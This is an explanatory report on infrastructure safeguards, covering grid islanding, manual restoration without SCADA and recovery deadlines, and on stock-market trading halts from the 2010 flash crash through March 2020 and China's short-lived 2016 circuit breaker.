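# Manual fallback, trading halts and grid islanding as safeguards against irreversible infrastructure failure

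## Stopping, containing and restarting a failed system

Operators of financial markets, power grids and other infrastructure prepare to stop a system before a fault does more harm, confine the fault to one part of it, and restart the part that stopped. A stock exchange stops by halting trading. A grid operator contains a disturbance by islanding, which means running part of the grid separately from the rest, with generation matched to demand within that part. Operators begin restarting a dead grid with a black start, using generators that can start without outside power. Restarting may also depend on manual fallback, in which people run the system by hand or on paper when its automation has failed or they no longer trust it. Operators would need these safeguards to work if AI systems came to run infrastructure or attack it.

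A trading halt is the simplest case. In October 1988, a year after the stock market crash, the United States adopted a rule that stopped all share trading for one hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 250 points. The hour was meant to calm the market and give buyers time to come forward. The halt itself repaired nothing, and trading resumed when the hour ended, whatever had caused the fall. In *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a research review for Britain's Government Office for Science, the economist Lucy Ackert found theoretical reasons to expect some benefit from such rules, but price data mostly showed that halts did not reduce volatility.

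Pausing a power grid is not enough to contain a failure, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. Suppose a storm cuts every line between a coastal region and the rest of the country, leaving the region as an electrical island. Its power stations can produce 900 megawatts, but its customers are drawing 1,000. Unless something disconnects 100 megawatts of demand almost at once, the frequency of the alternating current falls, generators shut down to prevent damage, and the region loses power. If supply and demand stay balanced, the region keeps its power and operators can later reconnect it to the rest of the grid.

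To restart part of a power grid, for example, a technician may drive to a substation (a site where power lines meet and transformers change the voltage) and close a switch by hand because the control room cannot operate it remotely.

Using one of these safeguards often creates a need for another. For containment during an attack, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises infrastructure operators to build the means to cut their control networks off from all other networks. In its guide, a fictitious electricity company does this in five steps: it ends remote access by staff working elsewhere, then remote access from its own premises, then the links to office systems, then the less important links to other control networks, and finally every outside connection. The Centre also warns that isolation will interrupt the automatic exchange of data between systems and force staff into manual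 processes. Operators therefore need to prepare for the manual work as well as the isolation.

### Two meanings of "circuit breaker"

Finance took the term "circuit breaker" from electrical engineering, but financial and electrical circuit breakers behave differently enough to cause confusion. In a grid, a breaker is a switch that connects or disconnects a line, transformer or generator. A protection relay detects a dangerous electrical condition and opens the breaker automatically, usually within a fraction of a second.

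A market circuit breaker halts trading, in one security or in the whole market, when prices move past a set limit. Ackert distinguishes three forms. A market-wide rule halts all trading after a large move in an index. A single-stock rule halts trading in one company's shares after a large move in their price. On the London Stock Exchange, when she wrote, the trigger ranged from 5% to 25% depending on how easily the share traded. A price limit leaves the market open but forbids trades outside a band. In Chicago, for example, corn futures could not trade more than 40 cents a bushel away from the previous day's close.

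The limit that triggers a trading halt is hard to set. The American rule of 1988 set it in index points, but as the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. Regulators widened the triggers in January 1997. On 27 October of that year, the Dow fell 554 points, or just 7.2%, and set off the only market-wide halt up to Ackert's review. In April 1998 regulators replaced points with percentages.

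An electrical breaker disconnects one component while the rest of the network keeps running. When it opens a line, the power that line carried shifts immediately to other lines and can overload them. A market-wide halt does not cause this problem within the market it covers, because all trading there stops at once. Trading is also easier to restart than a grid that has lost power. A halted exchange still has its records and members and can reopen at a set time, while the grid has to be restored piece by piece.

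### What a control room does, and what remains without it

Grid operators usually work from a control room, where they use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) to monitor and switch distant equipment. At each substation, a small computer called a remote terminal unit sends sensor readings, such as voltage, to the control room and carries out the commands it receives, so a false command can open a breaker. An energy management system, which is software that runs on top of SCADA, uses the readings to work out the condition of the whole grid and calculate what would happen if another line or generator failed. SCADA is one kind of operational technology, which the American standards agency NIST defines in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment.

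When operators lose SCADA, they can no longer monitor or control the grid remotely, but this does not by itself cause a blackout. Power keeps flowing, relays keep acting on local measurements, and generators keep running under their own controls. Sometimes the operators' screens stay on but stop updating.

A blackout is harder to recover from when SCADA is lost too. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States, studied that combination with NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. They asked eight organisations with major responsibilities for the grid how they would restore power without SCADA. All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly and with more people (FERC, 2017).

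Much of what they described is routine work that staff would do instead of computers. Control rooms would send crews to the substations to throw switches and read meters. Plant operators would hold the frequency using the controls on their own generators and report it by voice. In some control rooms, assistants known as "pinners" would stick coloured pins into paper diagrams to show which lines were live. Others would record voltages and spare generating capacity in spreadsheets. Several organisations would also send out line maintenance and construction workers trained to take substation readings.

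Nothing fully replaces the energy management system's calculations. Operators don't need them early in a restoration, because engineers have already simulated the few steps involved. Later, when more of the grid is live and conditions no longer match the plan, engineers would have to run separate simulations alongside the operators.

The work then depends on people being able to talk to each other. All eight organisations worried that mobile phone networks would be overloaded. They had satellite phones, but some expected satellite capacity to be limited in a large emergency, and the delay on the line makes conversation awkward. All eight estimated that full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day, even with SCADA working.

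FERC's finding is encouraging but based on narrow evidence. The eight organisations were volunteers, and the study team had looked for ones with experience of blackouts, hurricanes and other extreme events. The team read their plans, visited their sites and questioned their staff, but did not watch any of them restore a dead grid by hand. The study is therefore good evidence that competent operators have thought the problem through, but weaker evidence about how long the work would take.

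### Degrees of irreversibility

Few failures are irreversible in the strict sense that nothing can replace what was lost, so it is more useful to ask how much people can recover and how soon.

The mildest kind of failure only causes a delay. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), a study by a US expert committee, gives the example of a blackout that spreads across a large area without seriously damaging equipment. The grid can then recover fairly quickly and return to its previous state.

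A lasting loss is worse than a temporary interruption because it remains after service returns. If a company backs up its database at midnight and the machine fails at noon, twelve hours of entries are lost, however quickly engineers restart it. Similarly, restoring electricity cannot bring back a patient who died when a ventilator stopped.

The most severe failures damage the system itself in ways that take years to repair. The National Academies warn, for example, that the largest transformers could take months or years to replace.

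An operator may deliberately switch off a working system to avoid damage that would keep it out of service for longer. The National Academies describe utilities that may cut power to a substation before a flood because water does more harm to live equipment than to equipment that is switched off. Customers lose power earlier but get it back sooner. Such a shutdown is worthwhile only if the restart works.

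### The recovery deadline

A failure can also move from one degree to the next while people are still working on it, as batteries run down and fuel tanks empty. The recovery deadline is the time after which the normal plan can no longer restore a stopped system, because reserves have run out or equipment is damaged. Recovery under that plan succeeds only if restoration finishes before the deadline.

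For a grid that crews must switch by hand, a rough formula is enough:

restoration time = delay before work starts + (number of sites × crew-hours per site ÷ number of crews)

A hypothetical small grid has 30 substations. Each needs one hour of one crew's work, including travel, and the batteries that power the substation equipment last 8 hours. If 10 crews start at once, they finish in 3 hours, well before the batteries run out. Two crews would need 15 hours, so when the batteries run out at hour 8, they have finished 16 substations and 14 still need work.

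The 15-hour estimate is also too optimistic, because it assumes the last 14 substations take no longer than the first 16. Their batteries will be flat by then, so each may need a portable generator before switching can begin. If that adds one crew-hour per site, the remaining work doubles from 14 crew-hours to 28, and the two crews finish after 22 hours instead of 15.

Four crews would average 7.5 of the 30 substations each, but they can't split a substation, so two crews must visit eight each and finish just as the batteries die. Five crews finish in 6 hours. A late start can use up the margin at any staffing level. Even 10 crews fail if blocked roads delay them by more than 5 hours.

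The organisations in FERC's study typically designed their substation batteries to last at least eight hours. Most expected traffic to hinder their crews in a blackout, and one had arranged for helicopters. To keep substations powered for longer, crews would turn off nonessential equipment, and some organisations had installed permanent generators at the substations most important for restoration. Generators need fuel, however, and one organisation pointed out that the pumps that fill the delivery trucks need electricity, as may the doors of the garages where the trucks are parked.

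Computer contingency planning has a formal version of the same condition. In its 2010 guide for federal agencies, NIST tells planners to set a "maximum tolerable downtime" for each activity, and then a recovery time for the supporting systems that does not exceed it. Unlike the charge left in a battery, this maximum depends on how long an outage a responsible official is willing to accept, so officials can revise it in an emergency.

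Containment may also work only for a limited time. An isolated control network stops receiving security updates, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre expects operators to compete for fuel, chemicals and outside technicians in a crisis. In May 2026 the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a programme on isolation and recovery, which WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) announced to water utilities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA advises planning for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months", far longer than any battery lasts.

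A written plan doesn't guarantee that people can still carry it out before the deadline. There may be too few crews, or they may have lost skills because automation now does the work that kept them in practice. In the invented grid, if each substation takes a crew two hours instead of one, the work doubles from 30 crew-hours to 60. Ten crews would still meet the 8-hour deadline, finishing in 6 hours, but five crews would need 12 hours and miss it. Utilities have little chance to find out in advance whether their crews could do it, because a full rehearsal of a black start would mean shutting down the grid.

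Recovery may also have to work against an attacker, who, unlike a storm, can reopen a breaker that a crew has just closed. CISA now tells operators to assume that in a conflict attackers will already have some access to their control networks, and that telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable. Suppose an attacker in the invented grid undoes the work at 15 substations, so that 10 crews must make 45 visits. Five of the crews then have five visits each, and the work takes 5 hours, still within the 8-hour deadline. If the attacker instead finds a way to drain half the charge from the batteries, the crews have 4 hours to do 3 hours of work. If the attacker does both, the crews have 4 hours to do 5 hours of work, and they miss the deadline.

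## United States trading halts since the 2010 flash crash

During the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices lost 5% to 6% within minutes and soon regained much of it. At its lowest, the Dow was 9.2% below the previous day's close, but the rules then required a 10% fall for a market-wide halt, so there was none. In *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, an analysis for the stock exchange IEX, Connault (2020) described a consensus after the crash that a halt would have been better.

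Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly investigated the flash crash. They blamed a large sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund manager's computer program sold about 35,000 E-minis between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts in all, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to buy the rest.

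At 2:45:28 the price of the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. This triggered an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds at CME, the Chicago exchange where the contract trades. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, said the market reopened at 1,056.75 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%.

The price probably recovered because buyers returned, which CME designed the pause to allow. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so an end to its selling can't explain the recovery. Still, a single episode can't prove that the pause caused the rebound.

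The pause applied only to futures. In individual shares, where buyers were also disappearing, SEC and CFTC staff counted over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from the shares' values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. Firms that had to quote prices at all times had posted "stub quotes", offers to buy or sell at prices they never expected anyone to accept. Once the realistic offers were gone, only the stub quotes remained.

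The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, a kind of manual fallback. After a large price move, it temporarily switched a share from electronic trading to a manual auction. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) recounts from the official investigation that traders could send their orders to other exchanges instead. The safeguard failed to contain the trouble and may have added to the alarm, since some traders said the large number of switches made them think buyers were scarce across the whole market.

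### Cancelling completed trades

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, agreed to cancel every trade priced 60% or more away from the security's 2:40 pm price. They canceled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*.

If a share was priced at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $15 a few minutes later got it back, because that price was 62.5% lower. Someone who sold for $17, or 57.5% lower, lost $23 and had no remedy.

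A halt can only prevent further bad trades, whereas cancellation reversed losses that people had already suffered. Exchanges can cancel trades because a trade is at first only a record of an agreement, and the shares and money change hands later. Grid operators have no equivalent remedy for a blackout.

Cancellation can also hurt traders who did nothing wrong. A trader might buy a share at $15 and resell it at $38. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still owes someone a share and has to buy one at the recovered price. Traders who fear this have less reason to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed. In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer cancellation rules, which help traders know in advance which trades will stand. In November it approved a ban on stub quotes.

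Exchanges still had to cancel trades after they introduced new halts. In December 2012, Hewlett-Packard shares fell 79%, to $3.06, in the minute before the regular opening. Nasdaq cancelled trades in nine companies' shares at prices more than 10% away from the previous close, according to Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012).

### From single-stock halts to price bands

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved the first new halts, on a trial basis, for companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes, so traders could no longer avoid a halt by going to another exchange. The SEC (2010) hoped the pause would give investors time to trade at "rational prices".

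The rule had several faults, which the economist Claudia Moise lists in a slide presentation (*Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*). It halted large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a mistaken trade, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. A completed trade triggered the halt, so the rule could not prevent the first bad trade. If a broker mistyped an order and sold a $50 share for $5, the seller took the loss and trading in the stock halted for everyone.

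The exchanges replaced these halts with a system called limit up-limit down, which they phased in between April 2013 and May 2014. It forbids trades outside a band around a share's recent price. For shares above $3, the band for most of the day is 5% either side of that price for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

Suppose a large company's share has traded at an average of $50 over the past five minutes, and its price band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. Sellers lower their prices until the lowest offer to sell is $47.50, while the highest offer to buy is $47.40, which is outside the band. The share is then in a "limit state". Nobody may trade at $47.40, but for the next 15 seconds buyers can still buy the shares offered at $47.50. If they buy them all, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues.

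If shares are still on offer at $47.50 after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the company declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges. It then holds an auction, collecting orders and setting a single price for matching buyers with sellers. If that price is $46, the new band runs from $43.70 to $48.30, and trading resumes within it. The 15-second wait deals with a brief shortage of buyers, while the pause and auction allow for a real change in what investors think the company is worth.

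A share can also get stuck without entering a limit state. If the highest bid is $47.40 and the lowest offer is $47.80, no one is offering to sell at the edge of the band, so the 15-second clock does not start. This is called a "straddle state", and the listing exchange can choose whether to declare a pause. In an SEC staff study, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) found more than 4,000 cases in under four months in which a smaller security stayed in this state for over half an hour.

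The bands also let a steady decline continue, because they move with the price. The reference price in the middle of the band changes whenever the five-minute average has moved at least 1% away from it. If a share falls 0.5% a minute and trades are evenly spread, the average is about 1.25% above the current price, and the reference price can be roughly another 1% above that. The share therefore stays well inside its 5% band and loses about 26% of its value in an hour without triggering a pause.

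Moise and Flaherty compared the new system with the earlier 10% halts. Pauses became rarer in larger securities but more common in smaller ones. They found no overall reduction in cancelled trades, although the system was partly meant to reduce mistaken trades. Cancellations fell in the first phase, but they also fell in smaller securities, which did not yet have bands, so something else probably explains the drop. In the second phase, when all securities had bands, cancellations were higher than under the old halts. The comparison is rough because the data did not separate mistaken trades from trades cancelled for other reasons.

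### Market-wide halts

Regulators also lowered the threshold for stopping the whole market. Under rules approved in 2012, the exchanges measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. All share trading stops for 15 minutes when the fall reaches 7%, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the rest of the day. Unlike the bands on individual shares, these limits stay fixed all day, so a slow decline can reach them.

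Each of the two 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither can begin after 3:25 pm. Without the once-a-day limit, an index hovering around 4,650 could trigger repeated halts.

The rules fix the length of the halt, so no official has to decide that the panic is over. During the halt, traders may add and withdraw orders, but the exchange does not match them. Each listing exchange then runs auctions for the shares it lists. Other exchanges wait for the auction because they can't resume trading in a share until they receive its new price band. Connault gives an example from March 2020, when some traders offered up to $205 for shares in a fund while others would sell for as little as $187. About 25,000 shares on each side could change hands at around $193.

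Connault found that the public data feed shows almost nothing during a halt, while the exchanges' own feeds continue to show orders as they arrive. The 1988 rules were meant to give everyone a reasonable chance to learn about a large price move and respond, but traders who rely on the public feed get time to respond with little information.

Exchanges have an advantage over grid operators because they can rehearse a halt and a restart without closing the real market. The operators of the public data feeds run tests four times a year. In 2019, while preparing for the first test of reopening after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for the following morning. They also found that one data feed would have rejected the official closing prices on the day of the halt. They corrected both problems in March 2020, the month of the first market-wide halts under the 2012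 rules.

### 24 August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, and it involved exchange-traded funds, which hold shares or other assets and trade on an exchange like a company's shares. Before the market opened, SPY, the most heavily traded of these funds, had dropped more than 5% below Friday's close, and E-mini futures had fallen to their own 5% limit, according to the SEC staff report *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

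When trading began, the bands set off 1,278 pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The rest were mainly in company shares. The SEC's chair said some funds traded well below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund sells for $45 while the shares it holds are worth $50, they buy the fund and sell the shares. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them. That morning, nearly half of the funds' underlying securities did not start trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange, partly because of the exchange's own safeguards against a crash. But the delayed openings can't explain all of the volatility,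 because the fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile even though every Nasdaq-listed share had opened on time.

The bands could also start in the wrong place. When a security had no opening trade, the system used the midpoint between the opening offers to buy and to sell. For example, a smaller fund whose shares were worth $40 might open with a best offer to buy of $10 and a best offer to sell of $50, giving a midpoint of $30. Bands were then twice as wide as usual at the opening, so the fund's would run from $24 to $36 and block a trade at the correct price of $40. Moise and Flaherty call such midpoints "bad opening reference prices".

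The SEC staff stressed that 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause that day. But for the funds that did pause, repeatedly stopping and restarting trading was a poor remedy while traders could not price what the funds held.

### The four halts of March 2020

The new limits first triggered market-wide halts when COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and FINRA with advice from six large investment and trading firms, describes the four halts, each of which followed a fall of 7%.

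| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Reopening began | S&P 500 at the close, from the previous close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | 9:49:13 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | 9:50:44 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | 9:45:01 am | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | 1:11:17 pm | −5.2% |

The halts succeeded in stopping and restarting trading. Each time, the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The exchanges did this even though there had been no market-wide halt since 1997.

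Part of the system was manual. When a halt looked likely, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators. CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened for the announcement and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days, and CME let the trades stand. But the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had reached the official record after the halts began.

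The halt of 9 March also began later than it should have. Trading normally starts at 9:30, but many shares on the New York Stock Exchange open later because people help run the opening auction. Until a share trades, the index includes it at the previous day's price. If half the market has opened 8% lower and the other half has not opened, an index that weights the halves equally shows a fall of only 4%. Connault calculated that up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, more than four minutes before it began.

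SPY had already fallen by more than 7% at about 9:10 that morning, but the rule does not apply before 9:30. Futures had an overnight price limit of 5% at the time, and on three of the four days the E-mini hit it before shares opened. With the futures stuck at their limit, share traders could not see how much further prices might drop. CME widened the overnight limit to 7% in October 2020. It also began reopening index futures five minutes before shares after a 15-minute halt, so that share traders would have a current futures price.

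### Whether the halts calmed trading

It is harder to tell whether the halts improved prices or merely delayed trading. On three of the four days in March 2020, the index closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the halt. The halts were meant to give investors time to find a sensible price, even a lower one, so these closes don't count against them if the pandemic really had made companies worth less.

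The exchanges' working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices moved less sharply after reopening, and volatility settled at a level similar to other days in that turbulent spring. But halts are designed to begin at extreme moments, so some of the volatility might have subsided anyway, and the group was evaluating rules that its own members ran.

Its report does show that the restart relied on a few firms. The five most active trading firms usually accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of ordinary opening auctions. If several of them had not taken part, the exchanges might have reopened on time but with far fewer buyers.

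The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's global association, also concluded that the halts helped. In research announced as *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, its economists examined trading before and after the March halts in the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and in companies just outside it. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices reflected information better. The economists saw no sign that traders had rushed to sell before a halt. But they found that the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-stock ones.

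Independent evidence is less favourable about the first minutes after reopening. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change around an event with the change over the same interval in a comparison group. Immediately after the March halts, prices became more volatile. Trading also became more expensive because spreads, the gaps between the best available buying and selling prices, widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

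These results conflict less than they seem to, because trading after a halt can be calmer than the panic just before it and still rougher than it would have been without the halt. The second comparison is especially difficult for a market-wide halt, which stops trading in every American share at once and leaves none trading normally to compare with.

Single-stock pauses offer a better comparison, since some shares enter a limit state and leave it without a pause. Moise used this comparison in her study of January to April 2020. She found that pauses widened spreads, about six times as much in smaller securities as in larger ones. She controlled for volatility and trading volume, but a share is probably in worse trouble if buyers don't appear within 15 seconds than if they do. Some of the damage she attributes to the pauses may therefore come from whatever caused them.

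She also found that prices reversed direction after 76% of the pauses in larger securities and 79% of those in smaller ones. She interprets this to mean that most pauses resulted from a temporary lack of buyers or sellers rather than from news. The reversals could mean that the pauses gave traders time to return, as intended, or that prices were about to recover anyway and the pauses were unnecessary.

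The strongest research design comes from London, where the exchange adds a random delay of up to 30 seconds to the auction that ends a single-stock halt. Because the delay is random, Brugler and Linton could measure its effect directly. Using data from July and August 2011, they found that longer auctions worsened subsequent trading in shares that had been falling. They also compared days when a share triggered a halt with days when it nearly did, and found that halting a falling share improved trading in other companies in the same industry. The halted share was harmed while related shares benefited, much as disconnecting one district can keep the rest of a grid running. Halts in rising shares had no such benefit and made trading in other shares noisier.

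Connault asked who needs a 15-minute halt, a question these studies leave open. Computers can run an auction in much less time, so a halt that long is for people. Midway through the 9 March halt, he saw many orders disappear together for no visible reason, which suggested to him that people had stepped in. If AI systems took over those decisions too, the length of the halt would need a different justification.

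### Failures that price limits miss

All these rules respond to prices, but a serious failure may leave prices almost unchanged. For example, a broker might install faulty software that repeatedly buys shares at the higher price in the spread and immediately sells them at the lower one. If it traded 5,000 shares a minute in each of 200 companies and lost five cents a share, the broker would lose $50,000 a minute, or $3 million an hour, while each company's share price barely moved. No price band or market-wide limit would stop this. Someone would have to notice the losses and disconnect the software, or a separate limit on the broker's own trading would have to block it.

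Equipment failures can also stop an exchange. In November 2025, a fault at a data centre halted trading on CME's markets (Fortune, 2025). Traders know when a market is due to reopen after a price-triggered halt, but after an equipment failure they have to wait for repairs. A similar fault during a market-wide halt would also leave share traders without the futures prices that are now supposed to guide the stock market's reopening.

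## China's 2016 trading halts and selling in anticipation

Traders know in advance what will trigger a halt, so the rule can change their behaviour before any halt begins. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in either direction from the previous day's close stopped trading in shares and index futures for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day.

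The rule followed a crash in which the CSI 300 lost 45% between June and August 2015, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On Monday 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 pm, and trading halted until 1:27. By 1:33 the fall had reached 7%, so the exchanges closed about an hour and a half early. On Thursday 7 January the index was down 5% at 9:42 am, twelve minutes after the opening, and trading halted until 9:57. It ended for the day about a minute after resuming.

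That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) suspended the rule. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in Chinese market history.

Two days earlier, the CSRC had defended the rule in a statement that Science and Technology Daily (2016) printed, arguing that Monday's halt had given investors some time to cool off and that the market needed to get used to it. By Thursday it had concluded that the rule had a "magnet effect", drawing investors to sell as the index approached a threshold. It still denied that the halts were the main cause of the slump.

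Investors also had other reasons to sell. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reported that the yuan had fallen to a five-year low. A six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was also due to expire on 8 January, and the CSRC announced new limits on those sales only after trading ended on Thursday. Prices would probably have fallen that week even without a halt rule.

### How fear of a halt brings it closer

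The magnet effect begins with traders who are afraid of being locked in, meaning unable to sell while the market is closed. Suppose a fund needs cash that day and expects a halt to cost it 4% of the value of its shares. Selling immediately would cost 1%, because it would have to accept a low price. If waiting costs nothing when there is no halt, the fund should sell when

chance of a halt × 4% > 1%

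which means when the chance is above 25%. But selling pushes the index down and makes the halt more likely for everyone else.

Suppose five funds each face a 1% cost of selling immediately but differ in how much a halt would hurt them. The chance of a halt is 22%, and each fund's sale raises it by 8 percentage points.

| Fund | Cost of being locked in | Sells if the chance of a halt exceeds | Chance when it decides | Chance after it sells |
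|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| B | 4% | 25% | 30% | 38% |
| C | 3% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| D | 2.5% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| E | 2% | 50% | 54% | 62% |

At the original 22% chance of a halt, only Fund A would sell on its own, but its sale would make B sell, and so on down to E. If the chance had started at 18%, none of the funds would have sold. A small piece of bad news can therefore make a halt much more likely. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this selling to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do so.

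The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled the magnet effect in 1994. In his model, some traders have to trade for reasons unrelated to the shares' value, such as a need for cash. Without a halt rule, they spread their trades over two periods. With one, they trade earlier when the price nears the halt threshold, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

Traders with private information may do the opposite. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam explains his 1997 argument that they might place smaller orders for fear that a large one would trigger the halt. Dealers who suspect that small orders come from better-informed traders then offer worse prices on them, including to ordinary investors.

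### Why borrowing makes the effect stronger

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the effect can arise without panic or private information. Their model has two groups of investors who see the same news but disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The market closes when the share price falls below

(1 − α) × S₀

where S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fall. With an opening price of $100 and α at 0.07, it closes at $93.

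While the market is open, optimists can borrow to buy extra shares because they can sell some if the price drops. They can't sell once it closes, and a further loss might leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to sell shares to repay their debt before the closure, and the price has to fall far enough for pessimists to buy them. Optimists expect this, so they start selling earlier, which lowers the price even when it is still some way from the threshold.

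Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. Without a halt rule, the price is roughly the average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth. With the rule, the price drops to the pessimists' $90 when the market closes. If optimists hold 80% of the wealth, that is a fall of about $8 from the price without the rule, but if they hold only 20%, it is about $2. This explains the surprising finding that the rule increased volatility most when pessimists had little of the wealth.

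The draft assumes a market that works perfectly, where a halt can only hinder useful trading. The version that Chen, Petukhov and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* (2024) concludes that halts can make investors better or worse off overall. Even in the draft, a halt rule makes very large daily price swings less likely, which could spare some investors from being forced to sell, but it makes medium-sized swings more likely.

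The model also implies that regulators will underestimate how often a threshold will halt trading if they count how often past prices would have crossed it, because those prices come from a time when nobody was selling to avoid a halt. China's thresholds looked tight even on the old data. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone.

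### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

American trading halted twice on 27 October 1997, with timing similar to China's. Trading stopped at 2:36 pm, resumed at 3:06 and ended for the day at 3:30 after prices fell rapidly to the second threshold. Jian and colleagues cite a study of New York trading that month whose findings fit the magnet effect. In a laboratory experiment by Ackert and two colleagues, people also traded faster as the price approached a trigger.

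Jian and colleagues compared minute-by-minute trading in Chinese index futures during the four days the trading-halt rule was in force with the ten trading days before it. They looked for "jumps", price moves too large and sudden to be ordinary volatility. In CSI 300 futures, they found jumps in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%) before the rule and 10 of 624 minutes (1.60%) under it. The average size of a jump grew from 0.08% to 0.21%.

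Jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5% threshold, but ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price move would be downward did not increase. Demand to trade immediately rose near the threshold, with no matching change in the orders waiting to meet it. In a period without the rule, when the index made a move large enough to have triggered a halt, the distance to the 5% mark did not predict jumps.

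This is the most direct evidence from China, but it rests on ten jumps in four days. The study reports no major economic news while the rule was in force, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in the yuan and the fear of sales by large shareholders. It also excludes all trading after the first halt on each day, because the halt itself might have distorted that trading. Its results therefore can't explain the one-minute fall to the 7% threshold on 7 January, the most striking event of the period.

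American data cover a much longer period. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how Chen and his co-authors used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure what happened as the market approached a threshold, whether or not it got there. Volatility and trading volume rose, and large moves were increasingly downward. Volatility also rose faster closer to the threshold, as the model predicts. But a market that has already fallen 6% would probably be volatile even without a halt at 7%.

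The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020, which is evidence against the effect. This is closer to Subrahmanyam's 1997 argument than to his 1994 one. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) cites similar evidence from the single-stock halts that followed the flash crash, when informed traders became less aggressive.

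Studies of price limits on individual shares disagree. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites a magnet effect in Korean shares but a reversal in American Treasury bond futures. In China, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading cooled before shares reached their daily limits, especially when prices were falling. This is consistent with the result for market-wide halts, because a price limit restricts sellers less than a halt does. A fund can still sell at the limit price if it finds a buyer, and it can sell other shares if it needs cash.

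The evidence makes a magnet effect likely when a market-wide threshold is close and triggers a long closure. The evidence is weaker for wide thresholds such as the American ones, and nobody can say how much of China's fall the rule caused.

### Thresholds, gaps and the length of a halt

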